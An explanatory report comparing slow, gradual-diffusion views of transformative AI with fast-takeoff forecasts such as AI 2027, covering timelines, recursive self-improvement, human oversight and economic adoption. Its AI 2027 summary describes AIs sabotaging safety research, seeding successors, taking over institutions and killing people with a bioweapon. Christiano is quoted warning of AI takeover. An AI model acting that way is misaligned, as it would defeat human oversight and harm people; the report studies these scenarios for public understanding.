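# Slow-progress views of transformative AI: gradual change with humans in the loop, compared with fast-timeline views

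## What do the slow view and the fast view disagree about?

Researchers, economists and AI developers disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world and how much of that change people will direct. On the slow view, AI may matter as much as electricity or the steam engine did, but its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. People will take part at every stage, by turning new methods into products, reorganising firms and hospitals around them, and deciding what AI systems are allowed to do. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

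*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the fast view into three claims. First, within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting feedback loop will dramatically speed up AI progress. Second, that process will soon produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Third, those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. The most detailed public version of this view is the scenario *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

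Each of these claims depends on the one before it, and a critic can accept one while rejecting the next. Some economists doubt that automated research would speed up AI much, because new ideas get harder to find. Narayanan takes automated research seriously but expects the obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. They expect slow progress for quite different reasons, so evidence against one argument may not weaken the other.

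Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* in 2016 as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, forecasters often make this definition measurable by using tests such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. Those tests are stricter than they look, because the industrial revolution took generations and a technology could match its effect without ever producing a tenfold acceleration in growth. Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the change but not its speed, so people on both sides can use it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us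 to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution".

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a much lower bar, usually meaning roughly human-level performance across most kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually frame it, is an incoherent concept. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that an AI should be compared with a person who also has AI to work with, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is the more intelligent of the two. They allow exceptions where speed decides the outcome, such as chess, where a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They predict that few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect,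 so they disagree with the fast view about how far AI can surpass people as well as how soon.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. AI already helps write the code and design the experiments used to build its successors, but Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. If the process is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, proposed the idea in the 1960s, reasoning that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Toner's 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, says this depends on whether AI can do everything that AI researchers do. If it can, the feedback loop follows, and only something like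 the supply of computing power limits it. If someone still has to check the AI's errors, judge which ideas are worth trying, or wait for a trial in a real company, the loop runs at the pace of that slower step, called a *bottleneck*.

AI can do more of the research without an intelligence explosion having begun. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan lists the steps in between: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, faster progress, and recursive self-improvement. Each step can happen without the next, and recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. People on the fast side expect these steps to follow one another quickly, even if they accept that the steps are distinct.

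### Three clocks

"How soon?" can mean three things, each of which can be fast or slow. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of capability will arrive. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention into products, workplaces and institutions.

| Clock | Slow view | Fast view |
| --- | --- | --- |
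| Timeline: when does human-level AI arrive? | Opinions vary; an early date is compatible with the view | Within a few years |
| Takeoff: how long from there to superintelligence? | Long, if the idea makes sense at all | Years or less |
| Diffusion: how long until the economy changes? | Decades | Shortly after superintelligence |

People can seem to disagree about timing when they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists mostly forecast when it will show up in productivity and jobs. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Even among AI researchers, forecasts vary greatly with the wording of the target. In a 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047,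 and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the extra time that economic deployment takes, but they also list the gap among the effects of question wording. Deployment alone probably doesn't explain a 69-year gap, so neither date deserves much weight by itself.

Authors mean different things by a "slow" takeoff. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy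 has ever grown. Someone who expects a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense may therefore be much closer to the fast view than to Narayanan and Kapoor. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching AGI early doesn't imply a sudden jump afterwards.

AI could improve quickly long before it changes the wider economy. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems take over most of its research and improve severalfold in a year, but the company keeps the results in-house. Hospitals, courts and factories would still use last year's software. Economic statistics would barely change, and outsiders would learn of the progress only when the company decided to release something. Some researchers find this case especially worrying because governments could not respond to progress they didn't know about.

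Conversely, modest improvements in AI could change an economy a good deal without any leap in capability if they spread as quickly as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, put a chat window on a kind of language model that already existed, and it reached 100 million users within two months. It is only a partial precedent, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one.

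One of the main disagreements is whether AI's effects on society will keep lagging behind its capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long chain of causes between a gain in capability and its effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when someone deploys AI, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape them, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many readers found the claim so weak as to be almost a tautology. Fast-view forecasters can grant that the chain has been long for every technology so far, but reply that a sufficiently capable AI could shorten it by adapting to each workplace, learning on the job and solving the problems that hold up its own adoption. Electricity could do none of that, so the history of electrification cannot settle the matter. There is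 also no direct evidence, because no one has yet seen an institution such as a hospital try to adopt a superintelligent system.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People who hold the slow view expect humans to stay "in the loop", which can mean two things. In the *input sense*, a process cannot run without human work, so people limit its speed. In the *control sense*, people have the authority and the practical ability to approve, correct or stop what AI does. An economist who asks whether wages will survive automation mostly means the input sense, while a safety engineer mostly means the control sense.

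Slow-view writers link the human bottleneck to human control. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. People therefore remain a bottleneck, which Narayanan calls "essential for remaining in control". Those who do this connecting work see what the machines produce along the way, keep some understanding of it, and can delay the process when something looks wrong. They don't need to observe every task, as long as the whole process has enough points at which someone can look and intervene.

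Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI without having to approve everything it does. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they use "human-in-the-loop control" more narrowly than this report does, to mean that a person reviews every AI decision, and they are mostly critical of it. They argue that constant review loses most of the benefit of automation, and that either the reviewer starts approving decisions without checking them or a competitor with a less safe system wins the business. They prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls a person in when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold. All of these count as control in the broader sense used here.

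A person can be necessary to a process without controlling it. Suppose a bank employee must sign each loan decision that an AI drafts, several hundred a day. The bank cannot issue a loan without the signature, so the employee is an input and a bottleneck. But nobody can weigh several hundred decisions a day, and a manager would soon object if the employee tried. The employee still has formal authority over the loans but can no longer use it in practice.

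People can also control a system without contributing to its calculations. In nuclear reactors, an example from the same essay, automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed while people control the overall system. The operators would only slow the fast calculations down, but the tools are narrow and well understood, and the operators can overrule them.

The link between the two senses holds only under certain conditions, and recursive self-improvement threatens it. A closed research loop would need no human work, so the oversight that came with that work would disappear unless someone had deliberately built a replacement. Narayanan accepts this and names full recursive self-improvement as the point where the balance can break. The same note quotes OpenAI's warning that people could lose the ability to oversee research "they no longer understand". People could also lose control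 without such a break, as institutions stop depending on them one function at a time, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

The underlying disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool. If it does, Toner observes, people stay central almost by definition, and the questions that matter are who uses it and for what. Toner considers this a reasonable starting point, since most technology works that way, but doubts that it will last. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build general systems that can carry out long, complicated assignments with little review, and Toner expects them to do so if the technology allows and nobody intervenes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to push the other way, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Both pressures are real, but as systems become more reliable, companies have less reason to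 worry about errors and still have the commercial reasons to build autonomous systems.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor openly combine a forecast that people will stay involved with a recommendation that they should. Their statement that AI is normal technology is a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of".

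Predicting that humans will stay in the loop is different from believing that they should. An investor might forecast decades of human involvement and regret it as a drag on growth. Many people on the fast side expect AI to push people out of the process by default, and for that reason they campaign for rules to keep them in. Data on how firms use AI can undermine the forecast, but it can't show that people ought to give up control.

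The slow view's forecast, however, depends partly on people following its recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external" to those systems. These include laws, professional standards and a company's own rules about what its software may access, and they last only as long as people maintain them. In his keynote, Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless and until a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In the September note, he suggests regulating the closed research loop, which would make little sense if human involvement were certain to continue.

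Most of the argument about AI risk concerns what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether society could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast don't represent expert opinion, and optimism about risk is not the same as the slow view. Still, the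 finding fits the dispute between the slow and fast views, since people on each side can agree about what an AI system does today and disagree about the next ten years.

### What the slow view does not hold

The main proponents of the slow view reject the belief that AI is a fad, though the two are often confused because the slow view predicts less upheaval. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the conference. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to continue improving quickly. They argue that the pace of social change depends on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They criticise those who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and they want processes such as drug testing to become faster.

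The slow view can hold even if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, keeps improving. Some critics do expect deep learning to stall. LeCun has argued that language models lack the capacity to plan and a working model of the world, and that human-level AI will need a different design. That is a claim about how soon such AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor did raise possible brakes on research in 2025, such as the field's habit of crowding around popular ideas, but they said their argument would apply even if progress in methods could speed up without limit. A striking new model is therefore strong evidence against the claim that deep learning has stalled, but only weak evidence against the claim that hospitals change slowly. This makes the slow view more robust but also harder to test, since no benchmark score can refute it.

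The slow view does not depend on the claim that the human mind has something a machine could never reproduce. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to it, argues that "responsible scepticism" requires giving up both that claim and the description of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without understanding. A sceptic in December 2026 has to account for a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic found the proof by working with the company's AI. Williams concedes that the fast view has the direction right and that none of the arguments against it is decisive. At most, those arguments can show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than the fast view predicts.

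## What does each side expect to happen, stage by stage?

The argument about speed predates current AI systems. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to eventually produce a system that could improve its own design. He thought that system might then go from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks, or even hours. Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many tools and pieces of knowledge, which build up across the economy. Because firms copy, buy and steal one another's advances, Hanson argued, no single project should be able to pull far ahead.

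Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky to the Lincoln–Douglas debates in its standing among people interested in the far future of technology. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be "uploads", detailed copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. The future he expected was still fast by everyday standards, since he thought an economy of uploads might double every month or so. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project would capture the gains or the whole economy would share them.

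### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which people can check against economic statistics. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate for the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. Even China averaged only about 10% a year in its fastest decades, so the whole world would have to grow nearly twice as fast as China did then.

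Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would already be very valuable. Firms would therefore use weaker systems first, and the world would be changing rapidly by the time the strongest systems arrived. He thought most past technologies fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knew was that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He considered the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

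On this account, a slower takeoff means more change sooner, because weak AI has a larger effect. Yudkowsky objected to calling that "slow", and people closer to Christiano's position have also disliked the word. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still far too steep to ski down. In Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

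World output is also a poor warning sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued that AI could take the world past a point of no return well before growth accelerated. For example, a company's AI might gain the ability to disable power grids while the economy was still growing at 3%. A government that waited for the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition before acting could easily act too late.

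Christiano is now one of the most alarmed senior researchers in the field. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and so lower the risk, but thought it would still be exceptionally high. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also quotes him on "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

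A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave shorter-range estimates. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a takeover risk over that year closer to 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. He had changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. His figures are personal judgements, and he offered no model for deriving them.

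The warning is hard to classify under Christiano's 2018 definition. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within the following year, the takeoff would be fast. If factories and power plants took several years to catch up, the takeoff could still count as slow, even if people had lost control at the start.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

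Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They wrote it to state a worldview, so they do not try to answer every argument for superintelligence. They say that thinking of present AI as a humanlike intelligence is inaccurate and not very useful for understanding its effects on society.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates four stages that people often treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is turning those methods into products, *adoption* is the decision by a person or organisation to use them, and *diffusion* is the spread of that use through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so rapid invention need not produce equally rapid economic change. For example, a new model might read medical scans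 better than any radiologist. A company would still have to build a product around it and win approval to sell it, and each hospital would then have to decide who acts on the readings and who is liable for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole sequence to take decades for the uses that would transform the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working throughout, but at different tasks, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of their jobs. They take accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) seriously as risks. But they expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They recommend making society resilient to many kinds of shock. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to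 be a normal technology.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a world in which AI is already far more advanced than it was in 2025, and it doesn't claim that progress stops there. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They call this world their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so a reader cannot tell whether they would give the fast view a 1% chance or a 20% chance, which would justify very different precautions.

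Readers misunderstood the essay often enough that Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to it in September 2025. One misreading was that "normal" means mundane. They reply that powerful technologies such as cars and social media have always had large effects that nobody predicted, and that chatbots are already having some. Most observers were surprised when AI companions became popular and when chatbots that flatter their users contributed to the delusions that the press calls "AI psychosis". Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI's social effects over the next three to five years unpredictable, even if the technology stops improving. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought readers would not see from it that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view.

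Another group of readers began to agree with the essay because GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not have understood the thesis. It is about what happens between a capability and its effects, so a weak model does not confirm it. The thesis also does not depend on any particular effect that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. They consider the causal framework its core, and think anyone who shares that framework already agrees with them.

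The guide also compares predictions about technology with predictions about society. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario about AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social predictions mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This supports their view that one cannot infer AI's social effects from its capabilities. But it is also a problem for them, because "transformation will take decades" is a prediction about society. They could answer that the overall pace of adoption is easier to predict than particular effects such as AI companions. That is plausible, but it makes their forecast depend heavily on how well past technologies predict the pace of this one.

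### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates and numbers. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. By early 2026 OpenBrain's internal model, Agent-1, is speeding up its algorithmic progress by 50%. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person but is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, and *AI 2027* compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". In mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research.

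The scenario's pace changes in 2027. The dates and speed-ups below come from the scenario and its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which explains the reasoning behind them.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 times | About 4 years |
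| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for the best human researcher's whole job | 25 times | About 19 years |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 times | About 95 years |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – |

A speed-up of five means that one week of work with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same computing power. The forecast assumes no growth in the computing power used for training, because better software can go into the next model almost at once, while better chips take a long time to produce in quantity.

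A fivefold speed-up looks small given how capable Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superhuman coder to be. Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. They suppose that the agents' speed and number together make coding about 100 times faster overall. But researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and argue about the results, and a coding system speeds up those steps very little. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case, elite human scientists still direct the research at this stage, each managing large teams of agents, and people leave the loop when AI can also decide which experiments are worth running.

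Dividing the long human estimates by the AI speed-up gives short calendar times. Suppose the speed-up rises steadily from 5 to 25 on the way from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, averaging about 11. Four years of human work then takes a little over four months. The next gap is nearly five times as large, but the AI doing the work is also faster, so closing it takes about as long. The result therefore depends on the speed-ups growing at least as fast as the problems get harder.

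Nobody has good data for the later rows. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the last gap would take 95 years of human-only work to close, with an 80% range from 2.4 to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

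The rest of the story is about whether people keep control of the AIs. China steals the leading model early in 2027, which tightens the race. Later that year, staff at OpenBrain find signs that their AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending where the company keeps racing, the AIs design successors that share their goals and then spread through the company and the government. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has most of the economy automated by about 2029. By 2030 people may still formally approve decisions, but they have little real power, and the AIs use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method, which happens to work.

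Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors tried to get the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement roughly right, and filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. They put the chance of AIs developing the specific goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than a few months, but could not find a version they believed. All the authors accept that the scenario's good ending depends on luck.

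The title of AI 2027 caused confusion about when Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it will probably arrive later.

These forecasts have since moved in both directions. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would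 rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Timelines became slightly shorter again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on company revenue.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

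Their biggest reason was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI causes around 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they consider five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers overall AI progress, so it is not directly comparable with the algorithmic speed-ups in the table. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

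The November revision deserves some caution. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the estimate covers a single company. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Most measures of AI progress had also run behind the scenario until then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later raised the figure to about 75%. However, several simple extrapolations in the update give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 without assuming that automation speeds up progress further. The forecasts moved later and then earlier by years within twenty months, so they cannot be precise about the year. But an arrival in the late 2020s no longer depends on the scenario's most aggressive assumptions.

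### Positions in between

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their essay and *AI 2027*, but several researchers combine parts of the two.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could progress quickly without a superintelligent agent emerging. He expected companies to automate research and development one task at a time, using many systems that each do a limited job, such as writing code, designing chips or checking results. Together these "AI services" could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including develop new services. Drexler allowed that this form of recursive improvement could be fast. But no single system would need long-term goals of its own, so people could keep choosing the aims and judging the results. The danger would come mainly from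 people who misused the services or who chose to build goal-driven agents anyway.

The industry has since put much effort into agents, which makes Drexler's picture less likely in its pure form. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead noted in April 2026 that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Customers evidently want to hand over a whole assignment without first dividing it into limited jobs. A company can still apply part of Drexler's idea by giving each agent a narrow task and limited access, but that is a design choice. His argument shows at most that very capable AI does not have to be an independent agent.

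Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at the research group Epoch AI, expect transformative AI to arrive later than the fast view does but to have enormous economic effects when it comes. In a 2023 review of the arguments, they examined whether AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold. Investment can ordinarily add machines but cannot quickly add workers, a limit that would disappear if AI could do people's jobs. AI workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible under those conditions, but did not think anyone should be highly confident in it. Their late date makes them easy to mistake for supporters of *AI as Normal Technology*, but they do not expect the changes that follow to be slow.

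Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave updated forecasts in a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI, with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, can improve its own software enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of such a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

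The two agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability, and that the world needs a plan in either case. A 10–20% risk within three years is alarming even with a median of 2040. They also disagree about what AIs would be like once they outnumber and outthink people. Erdil's outlook is calmer partly because of his later timeline and partly because he is more hopeful that such AIs would treat people well. They debated how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

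Williams's "responsible AI scepticism" is more an attitude to the evidence than a sequence of predicted events. Williams accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly but doubts that self-improvement and economic change will be as fast as proponents of the fast view expect. His starting point is that they predict the largest and quickest transformation in history within a few years, and such predictions are usually wrong. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, though it would also have counted against anyone who predicted the Industrial Revolution. Williams still thinks societies should give heavy weight to the chance that the fast view is right when making decisions.

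All of these positions are compatible with AI being good at coding. They differ more over whether automated coding quickly leads to automated research, and over what happens outside the laboratory afterwards.

| Account | Coding | AI research | Wider economy | Human role | Main source of danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Weaker AI is valuable well before the strongest arrives | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one (2018 view) | People could lose control within three years | AI systems pursuing their own goals |
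| *AI as Normal Technology* | AI takes over tasks that people can specify | Methods may improve quickly, but effects outside the laboratory lag | Transformation takes decades | Controlling AI becomes a growing share of people's work | Accidents, misuse and inequality, along with drastic policies that backfire |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Superhuman researcher in August 2027, superintelligence in December | AI automates most of it by about 2029 | People manage agents at first, then approve decisions in name only | Misaligned AI, made worse by a race with China |
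| Drexler | One AI service among many | Companies automate it task by task, perhaps quickly | AI services spread to every kind of work | People choose the aims and judge the results | Misuse, and goal-driven agents that people build anyway |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Automated coding alone does not bring full automation | 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years (Erdil) | Full automation around 2040 (Erdil's median), with explosive growth plausible | People stay necessary until full automation | How AIs that outnumber people would treat them |
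| Williams | Rapid gains continue | Self-improvement is slower than the fast view expects | Large but more gradual change | People matter for longer than the fast view expects | The fast view may be right and find societies unprepared |

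## Why might AI take decades to change the economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new AI method must pass through several stages before it is widely used, and each stage limits how fast this can happen. In a World Bank talk on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan listed what slows each stage and how to measure its progress. He divided adoption into an early phase, when individuals start using a product, and a later adaptation phase, when organisations and laws change to suit it.

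| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of what AI can do) |
| Applications | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable | Trials of people working with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
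| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Small error rates matter a lot when a product has to complete a long job. An AI agent that handles each step of an insurance claim correctly 99% of the time will get only about 37% of 100-step claims entirely right if nobody catches its errors. Engineers can add checks and backups, but they have to do that work separately for insurance, farming and law. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help fit AI into advice on pesticide use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies have reluctantly begun to accept how much work adoption needs.

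Organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly where errors can kill. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Regulators demand evidence from real use because of failures like this, and gathering that evidence takes time however capable the model is.

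AI also has to learn some skills through use. Language models learned mostly from internet text, and Narayanan thinks that source has run out, so AI must now learn by doing. This can be slow. An article in Prospect explains that self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. A company learns about those situations by driving, but it can only send cars where they are already safe enough. Each expansion therefore depends on what the company learned from the last one, so slow adoption also slows improvements to the product.

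Many of the remaining obstacles are outside any single user's control. A hospital cannot rewrite the law on medical liability, and American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such reforms much less predictable than how quickly individuals learn. They also find that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job, because earlier software has already made the easy improvements and the delay comes from regulation or some other outside constraint. In competitive fields, the gains can cancel out. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, everyone has more to read and the case may not end any sooner.

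### How factories switched to electricity

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the electrification of factories as its main historical model. Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882, and practical electric motors went on sale later that decade. Most factories then ran on steam or water. A single engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried power down to the machines. Owners stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. The shafts had to turn even if only one worker was using a lathe, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

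The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. Later, owners installed several smaller motors, each driving a group of machines. The biggest gains came when every machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also put the factory on a single floor, with a lighter roof and more daylight, and shut down one section without stopping the others.

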